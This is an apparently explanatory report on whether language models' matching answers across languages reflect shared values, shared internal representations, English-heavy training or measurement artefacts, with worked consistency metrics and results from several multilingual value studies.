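# Does cross-lingual consistency in language models reflect shared values or a shared representation?

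## What could explain the same answer in many languages?

Cross-lingual consistency is the degree to which a language model gives equivalent answers to the same question in different languages. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and most of them work in dozens of languages. Consistency is desirable when a question has one right answer, such as the boiling point of water. It is harder to say whether consistency is desirable on moral and political questions, because people who speak different languages often answer them differently.

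A model that gives the same answer in many languages may have one set of values, make the same assumptions about evidence in every language, or encode concepts in the same form whatever the language. These explanations need separate evidence. For example, a model could encode fairness identically in Arabic and English and still defend opposite policies in the two languages in the name of fairness.

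### Piper's fifteen questions

A small test by the journalist Kelsey Piper, reported in *Do AIs think differently in different languages?* (2025), shows how hard it is to tell these explanations apart. Piper used 15 questions based on the World Values Survey, an international survey in which people in dozens of countries answer the same questions about religion, family, politics and morality. Some questions came straight from the survey, and others were written as a person asking for advice. Piper paid human translators to put them into French, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese, then posed them to ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. Each model answered every question three times in each of the six languages, including English, for a total of 270 answers per model. The repetition gives some idea of how much a model's answers vary within one language.

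Most of the answers were very similar across languages. In all six, the models strongly disagreed that men are better suited to leadership and that a son's education should come before a daughter's. Given a message from a woman whose husband had just hit her for the first time, they replied in nearly the same way in every language, telling her it was not her fault, asking whether she was safe, and saying where she could find help. The models often declined to answer whether people who dress or act as the opposite sex should be treated like anyone else. When they did answer, they typically agreed strongly, while only 12% of the survey's human respondents do. Piper concluded that language does not strongly determine a chatbot's worldview, and that "liberal values are remarkably consistent across chatbots".

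Some answers did differ between languages. DeepSeek encouraged a would-be protester in English and reliably tried to dissuade the same person in Chinese. On the qualities children should learn, one of ChatGPT's Chinese answers began with good manners and its English answer with tolerance. This second difference may not reflect culture, since DeepSeek consistently chose tolerance in Chinese, and Piper warned against using culture to explain what is often random variation. Answers also agreed more closely across languages on agree-or-disagree questions than on open-ended ones.

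Most of Piper's questions went through the API, the interface that lets a programmer send questions in bulk. A few went through the ordinary chat window, where Piper noticed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 thought about the question in English and then translated its answer. Piper suggested that if the other models did the same without showing it, that would explain the uniformity.

The suggestion fits answers from the chat window better than it fits most of the data. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude 4.5*, written-out reasoning is off by default when a programmer calls Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices* lists GPT-4o among the "non-reasoning GPT models". DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp can answer with or without reasoning. Alibaba Cloud's *DeepSeek* page gives no reasoning as the default on Alibaba's own service, though the default on DeepSeek's service may differ. So unless Piper turned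 reasoning on, the models probably produced most of the answers without an English draft, and any influence of English had to occur inside the model.

### Inside the model

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing, much of it in English. In post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant with a settled manner and positions, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters prefer or that fit a written list of principles.

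The model splits a question into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of processing stages called layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for every token, called the hidden state. These numbers can be pictured as the coordinates of a point in a space with very many dimensions. If hidden states for approving sentences tend to lie further along some direction in that space than hidden states for disapproving ones, that direction tracks approval.

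Researchers look for such directions with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that learn from labelled examples to predict a property from hidden states. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) writes a probe as ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the hidden state, W is a set of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and the function g turns the result into a guess ŷ. *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025) describes probes at every layer of a small model of the board game Othello, with one output for each of the board's 64 squares. To compare languages, a researcher can train a probe on English text and test it on Hindi. If it still works, the property lies along a similar direction in both.

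A successful probe shows that information is available in the hidden state, but the model may not use that information, as *What do your logits know?* (2026) stresses. Testing whether the model uses it requires an intervention. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) points to experiments that used directions found by probes for steering, which means adding a direction to the hidden states and observing what happens to the output.

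### Five explanations

Piper's reading is roughly that the models have one set of values and favour the same things in every language. If that is right, the same leanings should survive a change in the form of the question. Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude’s Constitution Have a Culture?*, found something similar in Claude Sonnet 4, in a test that varied the framing rather than the language. Removing the instruction to answer as a survey respondent raised refusals from 14.9% to 44.4% of responses. But on the 33 items the model answered both with and without the instruction, its answers correlated at 0.98.

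A model could also give the same answer in many languages because it applies the same epistemic assumptions in each, such as what counts as evidence and whom to trust. Two parents may care equally about their children but disagree about smacking because only one of them believes the research on its effects. A model that treated that research as reliable in every language would advise against smacking in every language, and an observer could easily mistake this shared assumption for a shared value. It is doubtful whether models do hold such assumptions constant, because Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* reports that Claude leans most toward rigour, which includes asking for evidence, in English and Russian.

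The model may also represent concepts similarly across languages, so that a question about fairness produces much the same hidden states in Chinese as in French. Researchers sometimes infer this directly from the answers. *MuBench* (2025), a set of tests in 61 languages, treats consistency as something that "signals shared cross-lingual representations". But a model can also give matching answers when its internal representations differ between languages.

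The answers may instead have a common source. This could be English-heavy pretraining or reasoning in English, which experiments can test by changing the reasoning language. It could also be post-training, since developers can train for consistency directly. *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (2026) reports that such training raised one model's English–Chinese consistency score on a multiple-choice benchmark from 68.9 to 72.3, but cautions that enforcing consistency too strictly could erase differences that should remain.

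Last, some of the agreement may be an artefact of how researchers measured it. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) compares eight models on Swiss ballot questions in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the votes, Grok on 83.3% and Mistral on 50.0%. But Grok answered Yes to only 6% to 17% of the questions, depending on the language. A model that answers No that often would give the same answer in all four languages on about 61% of the votes even if it answered independently in each language. For GPT-5.4, which split its votes nearly evenly between Yes and No, that figure is about 13%, so chance explains much less of its agreement. The count also leaves out refusals, and Mistral refused 42% of the Romansh questions.

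Answers may also match across languages because the response scale is too coarse to show a difference. *Do frontier LLMs still express different values in different languages?* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.4 and three other models scored topics from 0 to 100 for how important and positive they are for society. Arabic prompts generally lowered the scores for homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion, while the scores for gender equality and democracy stayed comparatively stable. A yes-or-no question could miss such a shift, since a score can fall a long way without crossing the midpoint. The test covered only four languages and a handful of topics, and translation may account for some of the differences.

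More than one of these explanations can be true at once. A common source explains how the model came to answer as it does, while one set of values or a shared encoding describes the model as it is now. The explanations can also work together. Suppose a model learns mostly from English text that daughters deserve the same schooling as sons, and it uses one internal encoding of schooling and of daughters for all its languages. A question in Hindi then activates the same encoding, and the model applies the view it learned in English. Here the shared representation has carried a value from one language into another, though measurement may still exaggerate how complete the transfer was.

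### Whose values are shared?

The phrase "shared values" combines two claims: that a single model favours the same things in every language, and that the communities who speak those languages agree with each other. The first could be true while the second is false, for example if a model's answers don't reflect the differences between Arabic speakers and Swedish speakers.

Survey comparisons suggest that this happens. Pourdavood chose 55 World Values Survey items, favouring those on which countries disagree most, and compared Claude's answers with results from 90 countries. On 31 of the 47 items with enough repeated answers, Claude's position fell outside the range of national averages. For example, it strongly disagreed that men make better leaders, scoring 4 on a scale from 1 to 4, while national averages ran from 1.73 to 3.69. This is partly because a country's average almost never reaches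 the end of a scale, although plenty of individuals choose it, so any one person who strongly disagreed would also fall outside the range. Even so, an answer that fixed cannot be what 90 disagreeing populations have in common. Claude's positions also barely changed when a request for advice opened with a sentence such as "I'm writing to you from Egypt".

Changing the language of the questions does not fully restore the missing differences between cultures. In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini survey questions in the languages used for the surveys in each country. The answers varied with the language, but the moral distance between Western and other countries was smaller in the model's answers than among the people surveyed, and the answers matched local opinion best for rich Western countries. *One Model,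 Many Morals* (2025) likewise takes similar judgments across culturally distinct languages as a sign that models do not simply reproduce each community's values.

It is also unclear what a faithful match would look like. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) collected the morals that readers in 14 languages drew from the same stories. The models' morals varied much less across languages than the readers' did, and clustered on a narrower set of values. But the readers' morals differed almost as much within a language as between languages. On a measure of similarity in meaning, pairs of morals from different languages averaged 0.42, and pairs from the same language scored only about 0.011 higher. Wu and Piper point out that language and culture are not the same thing. Spanish is spoken in both Madrid and Lima, for example, and no single answer in Spanish could represent both.

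### Same encoding, same side?

Whether the model uses one representation in both languages is also separate from whether it takes the same stance in both. The table shows the combinations for a hypothetical model that answers questions about inheritance tax in English and Hindi.

| | Same stance in both languages | Different stances |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared representation** | One encoding of fairness serves both languages. In both, the model argues that fairness requires the tax. | One encoding of fairness serves both languages. In English the model argues that fairness requires the tax, in Hindi that fairness forbids taxing the same savings twice. |
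| **Separate representations** | The model learned fairness separately from English and from Hindi texts. Both sets of texts happened to favour the tax, so it supports the tax in both. | The model learned fairness separately from texts on opposite sides. It supports the tax in English and opposes it in Hindi. |

Somebody who reads only the answers can tell whether the values match across languages (the columns), but not whether the representation is shared (the rows). A probe for fairness that works in both languages is evidence about the representation, but it leaves open whether the values match. People tend to forget the top right cell, where the representation is shared and the values differ, although this is common in human politics. Philosophers distinguish the concept of justice, which opponents must share in order to disagree at all, from each side's conception of what justice requires.

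### Changing one language and testing another

To tell the rows apart, researchers can change the model in one language and see whether its answers change in another. In *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*, Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2024) altered a model's weights so that it gave a false answer to a factual question in one language, such as where Alan Turing was born, and then asked the same question in other languages. If the false answer appeared there too, the model was using a common store of facts for those languages. Often it did not appear, especially between languages with different scripts, even when the original answers had agreed. The models were small by current standards, so the amount of sharing may have changed since, but the logic of the test still holds.

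Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) note in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* that a model might express matching political opinions in five European languages because opinions transfer between them, or because it holds separate opinions that agree by coincidence or as a by-product of training. To test this, they trained two models toward more left-wing or right-wing views using only English material. The models' opinions in German, French, Spanish and Italian shifted almost uniformly with their English ones, so coincidence is a poor explanation, at least for these closely related languages.

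Experiments like these should turn out differently under each of the five explanations. The common-source explanation has two rows because English can influence the answers through training or through reasoning.

| Explanation | Change in one language | Expected result in another language |
|---|---|---|
| One set of values | Train the model in English to take the opposite side on an issue | Answers switch sides too, in survey questions and in advice alike |
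| Common epistemic assumptions | Train the model in English to distrust a type of source, such as official statistics | Conclusions that rest on that source change; moral judgments that do not depend on it stay put |
| Concepts encoded alike | Edit the English encoding of a concept | The edit carries over wherever the concept comes up, whichever side the model takes |
| Common source: English-heavy training | Make the same change once in English and once in Hindi | The change made in English spreads further than the change made in Hindi |
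| Common source: reasoning in English | Make the model reason in Hindi when the question is in Hindi | Hindi answers drift away from the English ones |
| Artefact of measurement | Train the model in English to take the opposite side on an issue | Answers need not follow; apparent agreement depends on the question format and the handling of refusals |

A single result often fits several rows. The shift that Weeber and colleagues produced could come from a single set of values, but it could also come from a shared encoding of each issue, which would carry the effects of English training into other languages just as well, or from the model's reliance on English throughout. Repeating the training in Italian and testing in English would help separate the last explanation from the others, because a model that depends on English should transfer less of what it learns in Italian.

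## How is agreement across languages measured?

The simplest measure of cross-lingual consistency is the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer in two languages. For multiple-choice questions, *MuBench* writes this as

MLC(l, l′) = (number of questions where c = c′) / N

where c and c′ are the model's top choices in languages l and l′, and N is the number of questions. With more than two languages, researchers usually average over all pairs. The Swiss ballot test used a stricter standard and counted only the votes on which all four languages gave the same answer.

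The share of matching answers is easy to understand, but it can mislead. One task in MuBench presents two sentences and asks whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Google's small model gemma-3-1b got 32.7% of these right on average, no better than guessing among three options. Yet its answers matched across pairs of languages 86% of the time, most likely because it chose the same option for nearly every question in every language.

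### Right in one language, right in another

When questions have right answers, researchers can ask how often a right answer in one language comes with a right answer in another. Suppose a model answers 100 four-option questions in English and Hindi, with these results:

| | Right in Hindi | Wrong in Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| **Right in English** | 50 | 20 |
| **Wrong in English** | 10 | 20 |

Suppose also that the model picks the same wrong option on 12 of the 20 questions it gets wrong in both languages. Its answers then match on 50 + 12 = 62 questions, so the share of identical answers is 62%.

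Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly in English, 60% in Hindi and 50% in both. The probability that it is right in Hindi, given that it is right in English, is 50/70, or 71%. From Hindi to English, the figure is 50/60, or 83%. Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, call this probability positive transfer. *ECLeKTic* (2025) uses the same ratio for facts about subjects that have a Wikipedia article in only one of the languages tested. *LiveCLKTBench* (2025) also reports the share of questions answered correctly in both languages, because a model may have a high transfer rate even if it answers few questions correctly in either language.

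These ratios rise with general ability. The model in the example is right on 60% of the Hindi questions, so it would score about 60% even if its English and Hindi answers were unrelated. Only the gap between 60% and 71% suggests a connection, and part of that gap may exist because some questions are easy in both languages. *Are Multilingual Models Actually Improving?* (2026) criticises the standard scores for mixing transfer with general ability, and proposes a score that controls for how hard each question is for the model in the source language.

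### RankC

Comparing only the top choices leaves out how the model ranks the other options. Lim and colleagues therefore rank all the options by probability in each of two languages and compute Spearman's rank correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 1 when the rankings are identical, near 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

RankC, a related measure, gives more weight to the top of the list. It comes from Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*. An earlier measure had counted only shared right answers, and they wanted one that also registered shared mistakes. For a question with N candidate answers, the calculation goes as follows:

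1. Rank the candidates by probability in each language.
2. For every j from 1 to N, compute P@j, the proportion of the top j candidates that the two lists have in common.
3. Take a weighted average of these proportions, with weights w_j = e^(N−j) / Σ_k e^(N−k). Each step down the list counts for about 37% as much as the step before.
4. Average the result over all questions.

Qi and colleagues give the example of a model asked for the original language of *The Godfather*. It ranks the candidates Italian, English, Russian in English and Italian, Russian, English in Spanish. The top candidates match, so P@1 = 1. The top two have only Italian in common, so P@2 = 1/2. All three appear in both lists, so P@3 = 1. With weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the RankC score is 0.67 × 1 + 0.24 × 1/2 + 0.09 × 1 = 0.88. The score is high even though Italian is the wrong answer, because RankC doesn't measure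 correctness.

If the Spanish list were English, Italian, Russian instead, P@1 would be 0 and the score would fall to 0.33. Spearman's correlation is 0.5 in both cases, because it gives a swap at the top of the list the same weight as a swap at the bottom.

With ten candidate answers, a model that gives the same top answer to every question in both languages has a RankC score of at least 63%, so Qi and colleagues regard scores around that level as high. Two random orderings of ten candidates score about 16% on average, while two random orderings of three candidates score about 48%, so RankC scores from questions with different numbers of candidates are not comparable.

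Qi and colleagues tested questions in 17 languages, with about ten candidate answers each. The average score was 25% for BLOOM-3b and 32% for two other models, not far above chance. Making BLOOM five times larger raised its score by only about two points. These models are old and small by current standards, but researchers still use the measure, for example in *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (2026). MuBench rejects it for questions where only the top answer matters, on the grounds that the order of the remaining options may distort the result.

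A high RankC score may not reflect shared concepts. Scores were higher for pairs of languages with more tokens in common, and this overlap predicted the scores better than how closely the languages are related. When Qi and colleagues edited facts in a model in English, the changes carried over mainly to languages that scored high with English. But the researchers suspect that knowledge spreads through shared pieces of words rather than through a deeper encoding of meaning.

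### Agreement by chance

Suppose a model answers "agree" to 90% of statements in each of two languages, regardless of their content. It answers "agree" in both languages 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and "disagree" in both 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. Its raw agreement is 0.82, even though its answers in the two languages are independent.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

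P_o is the observed agreement, and P_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each answer occurs in each language. In the example both are 0.82, so κ is 0. If half the answers in each language had instead been "agree", P_e would be 0.5, and the same observed agreement of 0.82 would give a κ of 0.64.

In the Swiss ballot test in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Qwen and Grok both had 83.3% raw agreement across languages. But Qwen voted Yes between 45% and 52% of the time, so its chance level is only about 13%, compared with 61% for Grok. Applying the same correction for chance gives roughly 0.81 for Qwen and 0.57 for Grok.

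### The accuracy confound

A model that answers every question correctly in every language gives consistent answers, however it stores what it knows. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, does not remove this effect of accuracy. On a multiple-choice test, the right answers are spread over the letters A to D, so a model that is 90% accurate in both languages picks each letter about a quarter of the time. Kappa therefore puts chance agreement at about 25%, even though two unrelated models with that accuracy would both be right on 81% of the questions.

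Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure called κ_p to deal with this when comparing models. It has the same form as kappa but calculates chance agreement from accuracy:

c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (m − 1)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities the model gives to the right option in each language, and m is the number of options. The first term is the chance that both answers are right, and the second is the chance that both are the same wrong option. In the English–Hindi example, if we count each answer as certain, c_exp is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 / 3 = 0.46. The observed agreement was 0.62, so κ_p is (0.62 − 0.46) / (1 − 0.46), or 0.30. Cohen's kappa would be about 0.49. For a model that is always right, κ_p is undefined (0/0) because there are no mistakes to compare.

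*What if I ask in alia lingua?* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) used κ_p to compare each model's answers across languages. The study tested eight open models (1 to 14 billion parameters) on 13,844 exam questions in each of 20 languages. The questions came from GlobalMMLU, a translated version of a widely used test.

Larger models were more consistent. κ_p had a correlation of 0.79 with model size and about the same with accuracy. But eight models from two developers are a small sample, and κ_p can also rise because a model becomes more confident. If a model gives the right option 50% and the other two 45% and 5% on every question in both languages, κ_p is only 0.13, even though the two languages match exactly. Cohen's kappa, which uses only top choices, also rose with size, so confidence is probably not the whole explanation.

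All the models were more consistent on science and mathematics than on other subjects. Mishra and colleagues had expected this, because norms about ethics and society vary between cultures. Another possible reason is that numbers and formulas look much the same in every language.

The eight models agreed with each other more in languages with more Wikipedia articles, with a correlation of 0.92. This measures agreement between different models, so it does not show that any single model is more consistent between, say, English and French than between Amharic and Telugu. Mishra and colleagues also found that a model's answers generally resembled its own answers in other languages more than they resembled another model's answers in the same language.

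### Comparing answers with the same accuracy

*Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (June 2026) handles the confound differently, by comparing consistency only among equally accurate answers. Diskind, Trainin and colleagues had a model work through factual questions in several languages and combine the results. Consistency rose from 49.8% to 74.1%, but accuracy rose too, so they needed to know how much of the consistency gain was a side effect of higher accuracy.

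They sorted each pair of answers into one of three joint accuracy states: both right, one right, or both wrong. They then took the consistency rate within each state under ordinary prompting, and applied it to the new method's mix of states:

expected consistency = Σ_s P_old(consistent | s) × P_new(s)

This came to 68.1%. Accuracy therefore accounts for about 18 of the 24 points gained, and the remaining 6 points are an increase in consistency itself. The same calculation could compare two models or two pairs of languages. It does not control for some questions within a state being harder than others.

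### Why shared mistakes are better evidence

A model could learn that Paris is the capital of France separately from Hindi and English texts, then give the same correct answer in both languages without a shared store of knowledge. Separate stores are less likely to produce the same mistake, because there are many more ways to be wrong than right. Matching wrong answers are therefore better evidence of a shared store than matching correct ones. In the English–Hindi example, the model picked the same wrong option on 12 of the 20 questions it got wrong in both languages. That is 60%, compared with the 33% expected if it had chosen at random among the three wrong options.

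Lim and colleagues measure agreement on errors as negative transfer, the share of a model's wrong answers in one language that it repeats in another. Qwen 2.5 3B, which averaged 47.8% accuracy on translated exam questions, had a negative transfer of 0.44. That figure would be about 0.17 if the model's mistakes in different languages were unrelated and evenly spread over the wrong options.

But some wrong options are more tempting than others. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when different models failed the same question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found substantial agreement between models when both were wrong, especially when the models were accurate overall. A mistake shared across languages may therefore come from a misleading question or an error in the answer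 key that was carried into every translation.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares shared mistakes with a baseline in which each model's own wrong answers are shuffled among the questions, so that a habit of choosing option C doesn't look like a shared misconception. Researchers can also compare a model with other models on the same questions. If tempting wrong options explained all shared mistakes, a model answering in Hindi should share its mistakes with other models as often as with itself in English. Mishra and colleagues found that models resemble themselves most, which suggests that something particular to each model carries over between languages. It could be a shared representation, English-heavy training, or just a preference for certain letters.

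### Questions with no right answer

Most value questions have no answer key, so researchers cannot calculate transfer, correct for accuracy or sort answers into joint accuracy states. They can still use raw agreement, RankC and Cohen's kappa if the translated options mean the same thing. But a model can score highly on raw agreement without favouring anything in particular.

A model's answers can match across languages because it habitually agrees or disagrees, whatever the statement says. People tend to agree in surveys, and *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) puts this effect at around 10% before testing models for it in English, German and Polish. In the Swiss test, Grok tended to disagree. It voted No on 91% of the proposals where Yes was the progressive vote and 94% of those where Yes was the conservative vote, whereas a model with a political leaning would have treated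 the two groups differently.

Questionnaires can expose such habits by including statements that point in opposite directions, which also makes kappa more useful. If ten statements all assert that men are superior, a model that sincerely rejects the idea answers "disagree" ten times in every language, and kappa cannot distinguish that view from a habit of disagreeing. If five of the statements assert equality instead, the same model has to agree with those five and disagree with the rest to be consistent.

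A model can also agree perfectly across languages without taking a side, by answering "neither agree nor disagree" every time. Researchers can report how often a model gives this answer and calculate agreement separately for answers that do take a side. A model that picks the midpoint in a survey might still help one side more in other tasks, perhaps only in some languages, so researchers can also test whether it is neutral in practice. *Clash of Languages* (2026) pairs requests to argue for and against the same position, and has another model judge whether both sides received equal help.

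### How to count refusals

The way refusals are counted can greatly change a consistency score. Suppose a model refuses the same 60 of 100 questions in two languages, answers the other 40 in both, and gives matching answers to 36 of those. Its score is 96% if shared refusals count as agreement, 90% if they are excluded, and 36% if they count as disagreement.

| Treatment of refusals | Agreement |
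|---|---|
| Leave them out | 36/40 = 90% |
| Count two refusals as a match | 96/100 = 96% |
| Count two refusals as a mismatch | 36/100 = 36% |

In *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*, Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026) warn that leaving out invalid answers inflates consistency. They adapt Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa that handles many languages at once, by putting each invalid answer in its own category so that it never matches another answer. They also set the score to 0 when a model picks the same option for every question. On questions about everyday culture in eight languages, scores ranged from 0.31 for Qwen2.5-3B to 0.58 for Gemma-2-27B.

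This treatment makes less sense for refusals than for garbled output. A model that declines to give an opinion on abortion in every language is behaving consistently, even though it expresses no value on the issue. It is clearer to report separately how consistently the model chooses to answer and how consistent its answers are when it does. Refusal rates for each language belong alongside these results because they can differ widely. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* cites a study in which Google's Bard refused 90% of questions about Putin in Russian but only 19% in English.

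Leaving out refusals separately for each language or model means comparing answers to different sets of questions. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) avoids this by keeping only the questions that every model answered. However, models probably refuse the most contested questions most often, and answers in different languages seem most likely to diverge on those questions. *Clash of Languages* therefore runs its analysis twice, once removing only the refusing model's results and once removing the topic in that language for all 11 models. If the results differ, the conclusion depends on how refusals are handled.

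### Forced choice or open answers?

Forced-choice answers, such as a rating from 1 to 5, are easy to compare, but people rarely ask chatbots for them. Open answers are closer to ordinary use, but researchers have to decide when two of them match. In *MultiLoKo*, Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) accept an answer to a factual question only if, after minor cleanup of the text, it exactly matches one on a list of correct answers. They found low consistency when they asked the same questions in different languages, though this strict rule can reject a correct answer because of its wording.

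Researchers increasingly use another language model to judge answers. *Where's Waldo?* (2026) has the judge compare each answer with a reference answer in the same language, because judgments across languages may be less reliable. Value questions have no reference answer, but researchers could classify the stance of each answer within its own language and compare the classifications. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* does something similar, using rules to convert free text to points on a survey scale. The rules were right on 97.6% of 127 answers checked by hand, but most of those were refusals or invalid answers, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the rules handle subtle opinions. Judge models can also be biased. Goel and colleagues found that all nine judges they tested gave higher scores to models similar to themselves.

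Open answers also include reasons, which forced-choice answers leave out. A model might oppose smacking in English because of research on its effects, and in Hindi because it violates a child's dignity. Both answers count as "against", even though one is based on evidence and the other on principle.

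## How alike are a model's moral and political answers across languages?

Studies of moral and political questions report anything from near-perfect agreement across languages to large, systematic differences. GPT-5.4 voted the same way in four languages on 47 of 48 Swiss ballot questions. Yet when 11 models wrote supposedly neutral articles about democracy, the articles favored democracy more in Arabic than in Japanese. These results can both be true because a vote and an article measure different things.

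### Yes-or-no votes

The questions in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* needed no new translation because the Swiss government publishes an official booklet for each national vote in all four national languages. The models read a short summary from the booklet for each of 48 proposals voted on between March 2021 and March 2026, and had to answer Yes or No. The analysis leaves out a ninth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, because it refused 98% of the questions in German. It refused 54% in Romansh.

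| Model | Same answer in all four languages | Lowest share of Yes votes | Highest share of Yes votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.9% | 46% (Italian and Romansh) | 48% (German and French) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.8% | 46% (French) | 50% (German and Italian) |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 83.3% | 45% (German) | 52% (French) |
| Grok 4.20 | 83.3% | 6% (German) | 17% (French) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 81.2% | 54% (German) | 60% (French) |
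| Command A | 77.1% | 40% (Italian) | 54% (Romansh) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.3% | 54% (French) | 94% (Italian) |
| Mistral Large | 50.0% | 17% (German) | 82% (Romansh) |

Only Llama and Mistral differed significantly between languages, and both seem to have changed in how readily they answered Yes rather than in which side they favoured. Llama approved 94% of the proposals in Italian, which must include most of those where Yes was the progressive vote and most of those where it was the conservative vote. Mistral approved 82% in Romansh, but it gave only about 28 answers, and the figure would fall to about 48% if its refusals counted as No.

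The study also varied how much of the booklet the models read. Adding background and arguments left their votes unchanged on 81% to 96% of proposals, depending on the model. Most models' votes were about as consistent across languages, but Llama's and Mistral's were much less so.

GPT-5.4 may be consistent partly because it remembers the results of the votes. Its answers matched the actual results 97.9% of the time, compared with 95.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, the next most consistent model. A model that remembers how Switzerland voted can repeat the result in any language without favouring either side. The prompts made this easier by always including the vote's date and German title. The study found no significant drop in accuracy on votes held after a model's release, but GPT-5.4 and Claude were released too close to the last of the votes for this to be much of a test of them.

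### Articles that should be neutral

*Clash of Languages* tested free writing instead of votes. Eleven models wrote about 74,000 passages in 16 languages on 14 topics, including immigration, religion, AI regulation and public transport. For each combination of model, language and topic, the model wrote ten passages in favour of a position, ten against it and ten that were meant to be neutral. The researchers then measured where the neutral passages fell between the two sides:

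1. They turned each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. Separate programs computed these, so the study did not look at the hidden states of the 11 models.
2. They trained a linear probe to tell the passages in favour from the passages against, using only that model's passages in that language on that topic.
3. They applied the probe to the neutral passages. Each got a score s(x) = 2σ(β·x) − 1, where x is the embedding, β is the set of weights the probe has learned, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A score of +1 means the passage reads like the case in favour, and −1 like the case against.
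4. They standardised the scores and averaged them. The result is the neutral point for that combination.

The study then divided up the variation in these scores by its source:

| Source of variation | Share of total |
|---|---|
| Differences between passages by the same model, in the same language, on the same topic | 88.0% |
| Language, including effects that depend on the topic | 7.4% |
| Topic | 3.1% |
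| Model, including effects that depend on the language or topic | 1.4% |

The study's main finding is that language matters about five times as much as the choice of model. This comparison covers only the 12% of variation outside the first row, of which language accounts for 62% and the model for 12%. The first row mostly reflects the wording of the request, since each of the ten passages came from a different prompt and removing randomness from the models' output barely changed the figure. Language's 7.4% share of the total variance corresponds to a typical shift of about 0.27 standard deviations (the square root of 0.074), compared with 0.94 for the first row. So changing the wording of a request within one language typically made a much larger difference than changing the language.

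The effect of language was small but very similar in all 11 models. The average pattern of ten models correlated with that of the eleventh at 0.61 on average, a figure that would be about 0.9 without sampling noise, by the study's estimate. The pattern depended heavily on the topic, and no language was simply more conservative or more progressive than another. On public transport, neutral passages in Chinese leaned about 1.2 units further toward the case in favour than those in Portuguese, and the gap had the same direction in all 11 models. On most other topics, this gap narrowed or reversed.

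The models may agree on this pattern because they learned from similar texts or because they all received the same translated prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 translated the prompts from English, and there was no second translation for comparison. Within a single language, swapping near-synonyms, such as "about" and "regarding", moved the neutral point by 0.163 units. Changing the language moved it by 0.284, and changing the model moved it by 0.085. Word choice could therefore explain a good part of the effect of language, but probably not all of it.

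A shift in the neutral point is also hard to interpret, because the measure compares a model's neutral passages with its own arguments for and against. If a model argued for democracy more passionately in Japanese than in English, the same neutral article could score differently in the two languages. Some of the positions were odd, too. The passages on public transport argued for or against "urban mobility", and those on social media for or against "online content", which hardly anyone opposes as such. The gap between Chinese and Portuguese is therefore weak evidence that models hold different views on public transport in the two languages.

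Human ratings partly confirmed the probe's scores. Three raters judged passages in four of the languages, and their average ratings for each topic correlated with the probe's at 0.51 to 0.77. For individual passages, the correlation was only about 0.34, compared with 0.64 between two raters.

On average, language accounted for 8.1% of the variation on topics that involve values, such as religion and gender, and 7.1% on technical ones, such as renewable energy. The difference was not statistically significant, though the researchers had expected language to matter more for the value-laden topics. Democracy and gender did show the largest effects, and renewable energy the smallest. If the effect came mainly from different values in different languages, the gap between the two kinds of topic would probably be wider.

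### Moral dilemmas

In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) ran the widest test of moral choices, with 19 models in 107 languages. They adapted the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people around the world decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. They wrote 460 dilemmas in English, most with a single contrast, such as a boy and an elderly man, or people and pets, and translated them with Google Translate. They presented each dilemma with its options in both orders. Because models often refuse to choose, the researchers began each answer for the model with words such as "it should save".

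They summarised each model's answers in each language as six percentages: how often it spared humans over pets, more lives over fewer, women over men, the young over the old, the fit over the less fit, and people of higher status over people of lower status. Every model's answers varied across languages, with a standard deviation ranging from 14.7 for Phi-3.5 MoE to 24.7 for Gemma 2 9B. This figure combines all six preferences, so it would correspond to roughly 6 to 10 percentage points on each.

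In most languages, Llama 3.1 70B always put humans before pets, but it did so less reliably in a group that included Georgian and Filipino. In another group, which included Hungarian and Kazakh, it spared the fitter person only about half the time.

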